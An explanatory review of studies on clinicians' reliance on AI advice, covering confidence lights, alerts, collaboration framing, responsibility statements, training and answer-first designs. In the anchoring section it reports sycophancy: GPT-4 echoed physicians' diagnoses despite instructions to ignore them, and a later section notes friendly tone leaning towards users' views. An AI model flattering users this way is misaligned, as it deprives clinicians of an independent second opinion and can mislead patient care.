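According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating set the light's color. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only if it reached 100%, and orange in between. A low rating from one model could be enough to turn the light red. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 95% and 75% would average 88%.

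Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be very small or quite large. Graders gave 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable but less accurate one, and 1 for each sensible next step, according to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations. The score therefore depended heavily on whether physicians ended with the right diagnosis. The researchers had registered a plan for 50 participants. The increase to 72 is a problem only if they decided on it after seeing early results.

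Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial can't show which one helped. The benchmark figure may have reminded them that ChatGPT makes mistakes, with the lights adding nothing, or the lights may have caused the whole improvement. It's also possible that any coloured object beside a recommendation would have made them read more carefully. A larger trial could separate these explanations with groups that saw only the benchmark figure, only the light, or a light whose colour was random.

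It is also unclear how the cues affected physicians when the advice was sound. The registration's main question was whether they would reduce acceptance of incorrect recommendations, but the result that Qazi and colleagues give in their abstract is an average over all six vignettes. Very different effects could produce that average, as these invented figures show:

| Effect of the cues with sound advice | Effect with flawed advice | Average when half the advice is flawed | Average when 3% is flawed |
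|---|---|---|---|
| None | +15.2 points | +7.6 | +0.5 |
| −4.8 points | +20.0 points | +7.6 | −4.1 |
| +5.0 points | +10.2 points | +7.6 | +5.2 |

In the second row, the cues make physicians doubt good advice as well as bad. That is acceptable when half the recommendations are wrong, but in a clinic where few are wrong, it would make the average decision worse. Scoring the three sound and three flawed vignettes separately would show which row is closest to the truth, and the group plans to release its data when a journal publishes the article.

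The way the errors arose may also have made the lights look more reliable than they are. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, and it rated advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that a researcher had altered. A model is more likely to flag an error that somebody else has put into its text than one it made itself. The other two raters reduce this problem but would not remove it if the same case misled all three models. Qazi and colleagues have good evidence that cues can help when the errors are of a kind that other models detect, but whether the lights would turn red for natural errors needs a separate test.

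### Warnings when errors are rare

Suppose a warning catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. Its value to a doctor depends on the share of answers that are wrong. The table applies this warning to 1,000 answers from an experiment where half are wrong and 1,000 from a clinic where 3% are wrong.

| | Half of the answers wrong | 3% of the answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 350 | 21 |
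| Right answers flagged | 50 | 97 |
| Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | 87.5% | 17.8% |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 150 | 9 |
| Chance that an unflagged answer is wrong | 25.0% | 1.0% |

Participants in the experiment soon learn that the warning is nearly always right, whereas doctors using the same software in the clinic learn that it is wrong more than four times out of five. Trials with many planted errors are therefore a poor guide to how clinicians will treat a warning after six months, even if the participants are clinicians and the vignettes are realistic.

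A warning can be worth heeding even if it is usually wrong. In the earlier example of a two-minute check, checking saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above about 4%. Only 3% of answers are wrong, so a doctor has no reason to check them all. But a flagged answer has a 17.8% chance of being wrong, so checking it takes two minutes and saves an expected 8.5. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the 118 flagged answers, but mostly not for the other 882.

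Doctors should check any drug dose that could seriously harm the patient, whether or not it is flagged. If the loss from a missed error is 6,000 minutes instead of 60, checking an unflagged dose with a 1% chance of error still saves an expected 49 minutes. But a doctor may take a missing flag, or a green light, as permission to skip the check. Qazi and colleagues seem to have anticipated this, since they kept a standard safety warning on the screen even when the light was green.

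Flagging some answers can falsely reassure doctors about the rest, which can cancel the benefit of the flags. Suppose that, without flags, doctors would catch 40% of the 30 wrong answers in the clinic and miss 18. With flags, they catch 80% of the 21 flagged errors but become less careful about the other nine and catch only 10% of them, so they miss about 12 in total. A few months later, tired of false alarms, they catch only 40% of the flagged errors and still only 10% of the others. They now miss about 21, more than they would without flags. With these invented figures, doctors have to catch at least 53% of flagged errors for the flags to help.

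Alert fatigue makes the last stage plausible, and a recent trial suggests that prompts can have little effect in a working clinic. *Effect of Electronic Behavioral Nudges on Low-Value Preoperative Testing* (Sarkisian, Villaflores et al., 2026) tested alerts at a health system in Los Angeles. When physicians ordered routine tests before cataract surgery, an alert interrupted them, cited professional recommendations against the tests and mentioned a possible harm to the patient. The alerts were well founded, because good trials have shown that these tests do not improve outcomes. Physicians still cancelled only 16% of orders after seeing an alert. Over the following year, the share of visits with a test fell from 83% to 79% among physicians assigned to the alerts and from 84% to 82% among the others. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

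Those physicians may have had reasons to order the tests, such as a surgeon who expected them, and an alert about a low-value test differs from a warning that a diagnosis is wrong. The comparison with the vignette trial is still useful because physicians in that trial reviewed six cases in a supervised session with no patients waiting, while Sarkisian and colleagues tested a prompt on physicians influenced by habit, workload and other people's expectations. A red light in a health record would have to work under the same pressures.

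### Marking lines instead of whole answers

A single score for a long answer can hide one doubtful line. Suppose 19 of the cough note's 20 lines each had a 99% chance of being right and the allergy line had a 50% chance. The average would be about 97%, so the note would look excellent. A score based on the weakest line would be 50%, but the doctor would still have to find that line. Marking the allergy line would show the doctor where to use the two-minute check.

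More marks also mean more false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 10% of correct lines, 88% of error-free 20-line notes will contain at least one flag (1 − 0.9²⁰). To keep that share below 10%, it could wrongly flag only about one correct line in 200. Developers could lower the share by marking only the lines where an error would matter, such as allergies, doses and diagnoses.

The display also has to match the kind of doubt. A percentage or a list of alternatives makes sense for a diagnosis, since the evidence may favour one condition without excluding another. Either makes less sense for a line about allergies. The patient either discussed allergies or didn't, and a doctor who sees "55%" might weigh how likely the line is to be true when asking the patient would settle it. It would be more useful to display "Allergies not discussed" and prompt the doctor to ask.

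Lange and his colleagues have developed BODHI (Balanced, Open-minded, Diagnostic, Humble and Inquisitive), a way of prompting existing models that needs no retraining. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI* describes its two stages. In the first, the model estimates its own uncertainty, lists missing information and writes one or two questions. In the second, it writes the response that the clinician sees. For a simple case with high confidence, the response recommends going ahead and monitoring the patient, while for a complex case with low confidence it refers the decision to a human expert.

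In tests of BODHI on 200 difficult written cases, the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question rose from under 8% to 97%, and another model's rose from zero to about 74%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. These are large changes in what the models wrote, but no clinician had to act on the questions. Doctors also need a model that doesn't ask for more information when nothing is missing. If it asks a question about nearly every patient, the questions become another alert to click through, so a fair test would include many cases that already contain everything the doctor needs.

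BODHI also relies on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty to set how cautious the response is, but Omar and colleagues found that such estimates barely differed between right and wrong answers. The list of missing information may be more dependable, because the model can produce it by comparing the cough transcript with a fixed list of things every note should cover, without estimating its own confidence. If nobody mentioned allergies, the model can list them as missing, and the doctor can ask the patient before she leaves.

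## Does it help to present the model as a collaborator?

Citations and confidence marks change what appears beside an answer. A hospital can also change how clinicians think about the model itself, and a popular suggestion is to treat it as a collaborator instead of a reference tool. "Collaborator" can mean at least three things:

| Meaning | What it might look like in the cough consultation |
|---|---|
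| A description | The hospital tells doctors to read the scribe's note as they would a junior colleague's |
| A conversational manner | The software chats, thanks the doctor and offers further help |
| A way of working | The doctor and a model each list likely causes of the cough, and the doctor compares the lists |

A hospital can adopt any of these three without the others. A cheerful chatbot may only deliver an answer, and a doctor can compare two lists without thinking of the software as a colleague. Advocates often mix the three, which makes evidence for one look like evidence for all.

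### The argument for partnership

Presenting the scribe as a collaborator might encourage doctors to check its output more and make them less inclined to abandon it after one fabrication. A doctor who expects software to look up its answers may read an invented line as a record, but doctors don't expect a colleague to recall everything exactly. If a junior doctor says that a patient has no allergies, a senior one can ask "Did she tell you that?" without implying that the junior is useless.

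In the opening chapter of his book with Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane, Peter Lee describes GPT-4 as both smarter and dumber than any person, because it could solve a complex mathematical problem and then fail at simple arithmetic. Doctors make mistakes too, though often different ones. Lee therefore argues that medicine needs a partnership in which GPT-4 helps reduce human errors as well as its own. Kohane calls this "symbiotic medicine".

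Lee advises users to verify GPT-4's output in most situations and suggests that a second session of the model can help them do so. After an early version made something up in a conversation about metformin, he gave the conversation to a separate GPT-4 session to check.

A second session is easy to run, but it may make the same errors as the first. To check the cough note, it would need both the transcript and the finished text.

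Bokov and colleagues tested a more elaborate version of this idea, in which models wrote separate opinions in the roles of different specialists, reviewed one another's work, and produced a joint report. On 190 published cases, the joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both, and factual grounding was among the largest improvements. A language model calibrated against physicians' ratings did the scoring.

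Conversation between the models may not explain all of the improvement. Bokov and colleagues point out that a single model can improve its answers through repeated attempts, without talking to another model, and that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. They also cite research in which telling a model to play a particular role did not reliably improve its performance.

Lee is also enthusiastic about GPT-4's manner. He writes that using it is about "nurturing a relationship" and that it can feel empathetic. His argument about errors doesn't depend on this, because a person and a program can check each other's work without any relationship.

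### A trial of physicians and a model working together

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of collaboration as a way of working. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. The trial used the same cases and marking scheme as the one by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 had made little difference.

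This time the researchers wrote a long prompt that took GPT-4 through set steps. The physician and the model each analysed the case. The software then produced a joint analysis showing where the two analyses matched and differed, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and the physician could discuss the case with the model.

The researchers randomly assigned physicians, in small groups, to use the model either before or after first answering. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the model and read its analysis before they answered. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources such as Google and UpToDate, pasted the case and their answers into the model, and then kept or revised those answers.

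| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources (the AI-second group's first answers) | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Compared with conventional resources, AI first raised scores by 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and AI second by 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6). The abstract gives 90% for the model alone, which seems to be the median (89.5%) rather than the average. The model mainly helped physicians avoid very low scores. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the model's analysis, but fell in 12, or about 8%.

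Despite its title, the trial tested a workflow. All participants used the same system and heard the same reminder that its output could contain errors. The trial did not compare describing the system as a teammate with describing it as a tool.

It is also unclear which part of the workflow helped. No group saw GPT-4's answer without the joint analysis. The AI-first group could choose whether to look at that analysis, yet it scored at least as well as the other group. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from showing physicians a good answer, with the joint analysis adding less. The AI-second group may also have improved partly because its physicians considered each case twice, which could have helped even without a model.

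Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to their tailored system. But only 8% of their participants were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Participants also pasted in the full text of each case, so a poorly written prompt was less likely to limit the model's performance.

The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial provides little evidence about over-reliance. However, one of the model's outputs contained an error that a doctor might miss in a note. It stated that a patient had a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. One physician objected, and the model's reply thanked the physician and withdrew the claim. Advocates hope collaboration will work this way. But the researchers did not measure how many such errors other physicians overlooked, and at least 96%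 of participants in each group agreed that the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

### Whose view should come first?

Anchoring is the tendency for early information to pull later judgements towards it. A physician who reads the model's diagnosis first may consider fewer alternatives. Similarly, a model that receives the physician's answer may produce an analysis that leans towards it.

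Everett and colleagues checked 58 of their cases to see whether the physician's diagnoses influenced the model's. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of AI-second cases, but in only 3% of AI-first cases, although the prompt had told the model to disregard the physician's answers. The researchers connect the result with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Training can encourage sycophancy because people tend to rate agreeable responses highly.

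A second opinion is much less useful if it partly copies the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that a physician is right 75% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer in one case out of five. If they work independently and agree, their shared answer has a 99% chance of being right. If the model repeats the physician's answer in half of all cases, the chance falls to 85%. The physician can't tell from the agreement alone whether the model answered independently.

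The size of the effect in the trial is uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial. The 3% baseline is also puzzling. Physicians in the AI-first group saw the model's five diagnoses before naming three of their own, so strong anchoring should have produced a high overlap. Everett and colleagues suggest that physicians anchored on the model, but they base this partly on earlier work in radiology, and their overlap figures don't support it.

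Software could avoid both kinds of anchoring by having the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and by hiding the analysis until the physician has committed to that answer.

Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, argue that the clinician should go first, particularly during training. They want trainees to record their own reading of an image before they see the software's, because otherwise they have nothing to compare the output with. They add that some trainees might otherwise never learn to read images themselves.

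They cite Everett and colleagues' trial as evidence that clinicians perform as well when they answer before seeing the AI's output as when they see it first, but the trial doesn't support so strong a claim. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher overall (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Answering first may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat in the short term. That could be acceptable if it helps clinicians keep a skill, but the trial did not measure skills over time.

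### Does the partnership beat the model alone?

Physicians in the trial did not outperform the model, whichever order they used, so they did not meet the standard that a person and AI together should outperform either alone.

A larger study of treatment planning had a similar result. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 physicians write plans for difficult cases. The plans covered more of an expert panel's requirements when physicians had help from an AI system (66 points out of 100, against 53 without help), but the system's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians it helped. Plans earned points for requirements they stated explicitly, so physicians may have lost points by leaving out what they considered obvious.

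Some researchers conclude that the partnership between physicians and AI will be temporary. According to epocrates' summary of an August 2026 *JAMA* article, Emanuel and colleagues think AI alone will probably soon provide better care at five cognitive tasks than physicians or physician-controlled combinations of the two. The opinion article *Beyond autonomy* argues for AI teammates instead of AI doctors. It notes that Google DeepMind's AMIE outscored primary care physicians on 30 of 32 criteria for diagnostic conversations, but that those conversations were in text, with unlimited time and no real patients.

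That objection has some merit, because a vignette removes much of what a physician contributes: someone has already questioned the patient, examined her and decided what to write down. In the cough consultation, the doctor was in the room and may remember that nobody discussed allergies, while a model drafting from a transcript has only what the recording picked up. The argument for partnership may therefore be stronger for checking a note than for solving a written case, although these studies tested only written cases.

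### How far a model resembles a colleague

Describing the model as a colleague will make physicians more careful only if they are careful with colleagues' advice, and often they aren't. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, incorrect advice misled physicians about as much whether they thought it came from a human expert or from AI. The human source was described as an expert rather than a fallible junior, so this isn't an exact test of presenting the model as a collaborator, but the results give no sign that a human source makes physicians sceptical.

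Hanhart and Zohar identify several differences between a model and a colleague. Clinicians can ask a radiologist to defend a reading and can hold the radiologist responsible for it. They usually consult a colleague when they are in doubt, whereas software produces an output for every case. One radiologist's mistakes mostly come from fatigue or a particular blind spot, but a model repeats its mistakes wherever hospitals use it, so asking another doctor who uses the same model is a poor safeguard. Their example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction tool in hundreds of US hospitals, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an external test.

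Their argument is mainly about diagnostic software that cannot answer questions. A language model can answer them, which makes it seem more like a colleague, but its explanation of a fabricated line may also be fabricated.

Clinicians who want to question software need evidence to check its output against. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study by Lebovitz and colleagues, who observed radiologists in three hospital departments. In one department, radiologists worked through their disagreements with the software, using chest CT scans that let them scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare older images. In the other two, radiologists accepted or dismissed the output with little scrutiny. A single X-ray of a hand, for example, gave them almost nothing to investigate. Similarly, a doctor can check a scribe's note against a searchable recording, but has little more than memory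 to rely on if the scribe deletes it.

### Can anybody trust software?

Calling the model a "colleague" also raises a philosophical problem. Hanhart and Zohar describe the philosopher Hatherley's view that people can rely on medical AI but can't trust it. A colleague who lets us down may have betrayed us, because they made a commitment and could have kept it. Software, like a bridge, can fail but can't betray us, because it makes no commitments and can't be held responsible. On this view, a hospital that calls its AI scribe a colleague encourages people to make the mistake of trusting software they can only rely on.

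According to Hanhart and Zohar, Ferrario and colleagues reply that trust need not involve commitments, and that trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring it less. A doctor who compares every line of the scribe's note with the recording relies on the scribe without trusting it in this sense. If the doctor later checks only the doses and allergies, she trusts the scribe with the rest of the note.

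Hanhart and Zohar use this definition to criticise courses that teach calibrated trust. They argue that if trust means less checking, such courses cultivate the attitude they are supposed to guard against. They would reserve trust for the people and institutions behind the software, such as its developer, the regulator and the hospital, which can answer for their decisions. They recommend that clinicians rely on a particular output, rather than trust it, in proportion to the evidence that it is right for the patient.

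The advice about outputs is sensible, but the criticism goes too far. Less monitoring is sometimes correct, as when a doctor doesn't check the line about the patient's hobbies. Calibrated trust, in Ferrario and colleagues' sense, could mean monitoring less only where errors are rare or harmless. Hanhart and Zohar acknowledge that the disagreement may be partly about words.

Hatherley's point about commitments matters in practice however trust is defined. A colleague who writes a note usually signs it and shares responsibility for it, but only the doctor signs the scribe's note. If calling the scribe a "colleague" makes doctors feel that someone else is also responsible for the text, they may check it less.

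Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), tested something close to presenting the model as a collaborator. They randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to different statements about who was responsible for a diagnosis, and analysed 96, with 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes, giving a first answer before receiving advice from GPT-5.2. One group read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. Physicians in another group were reminded of responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's. A control group received no statement about responsibility.

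| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminders at disagreements | 71.7% | 0.04 |

The fall in accuracy under equal responsibility was not statistically significant (confidence interval −19.9 to 0.7 points), but the increase in the gap between confidence and accuracy was. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility feel less of it, though they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. The gap seems to be the difference between each physician's average confidence and average accuracy. If so, it doesn't show whether physicians were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

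Compared with the control group, physicians in both of the other groups changed their answers more often, found the task less demanding and rated the collaboration as more effective. Yet one of these groups had the highest accuracy in the experiment and the other had the lowest. Physicians' sense of how well they are collaborating is therefore unreliable.

### Companions, tools and machines

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, directly tested the effect of different descriptions of language models, but on the general public rather than clinicians. They randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The "machine" video explained how a language model predicts the next word, the "tool" video showed everyday uses such as summarising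 text, and the "companion" video presented language models as social partners. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, to 5.0, compared with 4.5 in the other groups. Ratings for emotional capacities rose from 1.6 to 2.2, so most people still doubted that a language model has feelings. But stated trust in the output was higher after the tool video (4.8) than after the companion video (4.3).

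Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants in the four groups gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time, and the videos made no significant difference. A description can apparently change what people believe about a model without changing how much they rely on it.

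The machine video did have one useful effect. People who had seen it agreed with 57% of Theta's self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning how a model works makes people more sceptical. But readers can see that something is wrong when an answer contradicts itself. The allergy line in the cough note contradicts nothing, so the same scepticism might not help a doctor find it.

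The video presented the model as a companion and emphasised social connection, whereas a hospital would present it as a colleague who can make mistakes. The experiment gives some reason for caution about humanlike descriptions in general, but not much, because reliance hardly changed.

### A friendly manner

Conversational warmth is easier to isolate, because researchers can change an answer's tone without changing its content. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 members of the public six difficult multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. About half the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line. All participants could search the web, and a browser extension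 recorded which pages they opened.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm (P = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth encourages over-reliance indirectly. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people opened other sources, and it did not significantly reduce their accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong (P = 0.347). Participants who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still be inaccurate, because they had to choose the right answer from three others.

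Warmth may make people agree more with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.057), as did the estimate for all answers combined (P = 0.077). If so, the harm depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, which was half the time in this experiment.

Participants' habits seemed to affect whether they checked answers more than the chatbot's tone did. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Clinicians might have firmer habits, or phrases like "Amazing question!" might irritate them and make them suspicious. The neutral chatbot also scored above the midpoint for warmth, so a hospital can't assume that users will find its software neutral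 just because nobody designed it to seem warm.

A model with a friendly tone can also flatter physicians by leaning towards their diagnosis, which changes the substance of its advice. Yazan and colleagues kept the facts identical in both versions, so they did not test this. A hospital could remove the emojis and thanks and still have the problem.

### Which kind of collaboration has support?

The evidence from clinicians favours having the physician and the model both analyse a case, but it comes from written cases and doesn't show that comparing the two analyses produced the benefit. The evidence against a warm manner is modest and comes from members of the public. Support for describing the model as a fallible colleague comes mainly from argument. The closest experiment with physicians, which was on shared responsibility, suggests that this description could backfire if it implies that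 someone else will answer for mistakes.

A hospital could therefore adopt the comparison without the rest. For the cough note, the doctor could mark "allergies not discussed" during the consultation, before seeing the draft, and the software could then flag the conflicting allergy line. This would give the doctor an independent view to compare with the draft. A trial with real notes would be needed to show whether this catches enough fabrications to justify the extra step.

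## Can training, reminders and professional duty make clinicians check?

Somebody still has to read each draft carefully, whatever the hospital displays beside it. An issue brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians' work shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output. AHRQ doubts that people review consistently enough, because they tend to watch a reliable system less closely and rely on it most when they are busy. Hospitals often introduce AI to reduce effort, and clinicians may have to review less carefully to get the full saving.

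The brief also mentions the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it than when they read it. A doctor who lets a scribe write the cough note may therefore remember less of the conversation. That would weaken the quickest check on the allergy line, which is the doctor's memory that nobody mentioned allergies.

Hospitals and regulators can try to improve clinicians' review of AI output by teaching them about AI, prompting them to think before they accept the output, or holding them responsible for errors.

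### What a course in AI adds

All participants in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, took a training course before the trial began. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required at least 10 hours on using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. The course also had to include hands-on practice, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*. LUMS, the Lahore university that ran the trial, says participants received 20 hours of training, which covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong.

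The researchers then randomly assigned 60 physicians to diagnose up to six vignettes in 75 minutes, using either conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4o. The 58 who finished averaged 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and later in *Nature Health*.

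Both groups had taken the course, so the 27.5 points measure what access to the model added for trained physicians, not what the training added. In the US trial by Goh and colleagues, which did not require a course, access to GPT-4 raised scores by only two points. The course may explain some of the difference between the trials, but the US physicians scored 74% without the model, which left them much less room to improve, and the two trials used different versions of GPT-4.

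The gain doesn't show that trained physicians were good at detecting errors either. Akhtar's scoring scheme awards points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the best final diagnosis and sensible next steps. A physician who copies a good answer gets the points without checking anything. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, or about 83%. Suppose physicians had copied its whole answer in 71.5% of cases, chosen at random, and ignored it in the rest. Their average would have been the same as the real one:

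0.715 × 82.9 + 0.285 × 42.6 ≈ 71.4

The real physicians were probably more selective than that. LUMS reports that physicians outscored the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, attributes this to warning signs and contextual details that the model seems to have missed. This is the trial's best hint that physicians improved on the model's work. But a physician can outscore the model by adding a next step it left out, while still accepting an error elsewhere in its answer.

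A later trial by Qazi's group did plant errors, but it had no untrained group either, so it can't support Ashoo's claim that AI literacy training made no difference to automation bias. To measure the effect of training, the researchers would have to train a random half of the physicians and give half of each group flawed advice. If flawed advice lowered untrained physicians' scores by 20 points and trained physicians' scores by 14, the training would have prevented six points of that loss. They would also need to confirm that trained physicians still accepted sound advice.

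A hospital that runs a course also has trouble finding out whether it worked. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that no validated test exists for the skills being taught. The most common questionnaire on digital health skills dates from 2006 and asks people how competent they feel, and respondents consistently overestimate their abilities. A certificate therefore shows only that a doctor attended. Asking doctors to find a few invented lines in a draft would test them more directly. It would also give them prompt feedback on the lines they missed, which they rarely get in a clinic.

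### Medical training and wrong suggestions

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also compared people with different amounts of training, but in medicine rather than AI. None of the 21 participants had formal education in AI. Eleven had completed their medical training, and ten were students or trainees.

Each participant read the records of four real children and decided whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, participants had help from ADIS, software that underlines sentences matching the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis based on how many criteria it finds. ADIS doesn't generate text. Its suggestion was wrong for two of the eight children in the study.

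| Participants using ADIS | Correct decisions when ADIS was right | Correct decisions when ADIS was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical training incomplete | 11 of 16 (68.8%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Medical training complete | 9 of 16 (56.3%) | 4 of 6 (66.7%) |
| All | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 4 of 10 (40.0%) |

The effect of a wrong suggestion differed significantly between trainees and experienced clinicians (P = 0.031). Leroy and colleagues conclude that trainees accept AI uncritically, while experienced clinicians resist its errors but may also ignore good suggestions. However, their evidence on wrong suggestions consists of ten decisions, only four of them by trainees. The breast-imaging residents showed a similar difference in how well they resisted wrong estimates.

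Correct suggestions did not clearly help either. Participants without ADIS made the right decision 66.7% of the time, slightly more often than those given a correct suggestion, although the mix of cases differed. Participants using ADIS were about as confident when it was wrong (1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2) as when it was right (1.31).

In one of the two cases with a wrong suggestion, ADIS suggested that the child did not have autism, but the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child did. Only two of the six participants who saw the suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who worked without ADIS. The difference is a single decision, so most of the errors may have come from missing that sentence in a long record rather than from trusting the software.

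Leroy and colleagues recommend AI literacy training for anyone who uses such a tool. This is a sensible precaution, but they did not test any training, and their result is more useful for choosing who should review a hospital's AI output than for deciding what to teach those reviewers.

### Asking physicians to judge the AI

A reminder is cheaper than a course and arrives when the clinician needs it. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested a reminder with 20 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. The physicians read 20 written cases based on real patients, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from AI Monshin, a tablet program that questions patients in the waiting room. The list included the correct diagnosis in half the cases. Physicians had three minutes per case to name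 up to three diagnoses.

Ten physicians also had to consider whether the correct diagnosis was on the list and answer yes or no. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the ten who were not asked. With so few participants, the result is compatible with anything from a gain of about four points to a loss of about 13.

When asked whether a list contained the diagnosis, physicians correctly said yes for 87 of 100 lists that did, but correctly said no for only 36 of 100 that did not. They said yes three-quarters of the time, although only half the lists contained the diagnosis. They had to state a judgement, but the question gave them no new way to reach one.

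Answering the question may even have made physicians more trusting. At the end, those who had answered it typically expected AI Monshin to be right 72.5% of the time, compared with 45% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, but physicians who had just written "yes" 15 times could easily have concluded that the software was good.

Sakamoto and colleagues found that physicians who judged a list correctly were more likely to diagnose the case correctly (54.5% against 20.8%), and they suggest that better calibration could improve diagnosis. But it could just as well be that knowing the diagnosis helps physicians judge the list. A physician who knows that the patient has appendicitis can easily tell whether appendicitis is on the list, so the ability to judge the list may largely come from knowing the diagnosis.

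They also cite research in which a specific prompt, such as asking where the inconsistencies are, worked better than a general request to think again. For the cough note, a doctor can easily just say yes to "Have you checked this draft?" but would need to go back to the conversation to answer "Who mentioned allergies, and when?" Prompts that include information, like the accuracy figure and traffic light tested by Qazi and colleagues, may work even better.

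### Making physicians answer first

Cognitive forcing goes further than a reminder because it makes people think before they can continue. In the usual version, clinicians must give their own answer before seeing the AI's. They can then compare the two, which should make an error in the AI's answer easier to notice.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with an AI that gradually failed. Their 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. They read in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to classify each recording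 before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their answer.

Answering first did not help. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52.1% of the time and the others 64.6%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The last block is hard to interpret because the researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture of the heartbeat as an extra clue that something was wrong.

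Participants' first answers about the recordings remained about equally accurate throughout. Once the AI became unreliable, their final answers were worse than their first ones, which means they were giving up right answers for wrong advice. They also became less confident in their first answers, although these had not got worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent AI doubted themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing the AI's decline without a prompt, and 18 did when asked directly.

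Results from other tasks are mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis improved, but they did not clearly outperform those who saw it first. *Who Does What?*, an article on the roles people give language models, cites work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse. Judging a heart sound is a quick yes-or-no decision, with few reasons to weigh against the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing might help more with a diagnosis, because the physician could write down the findings that support it.

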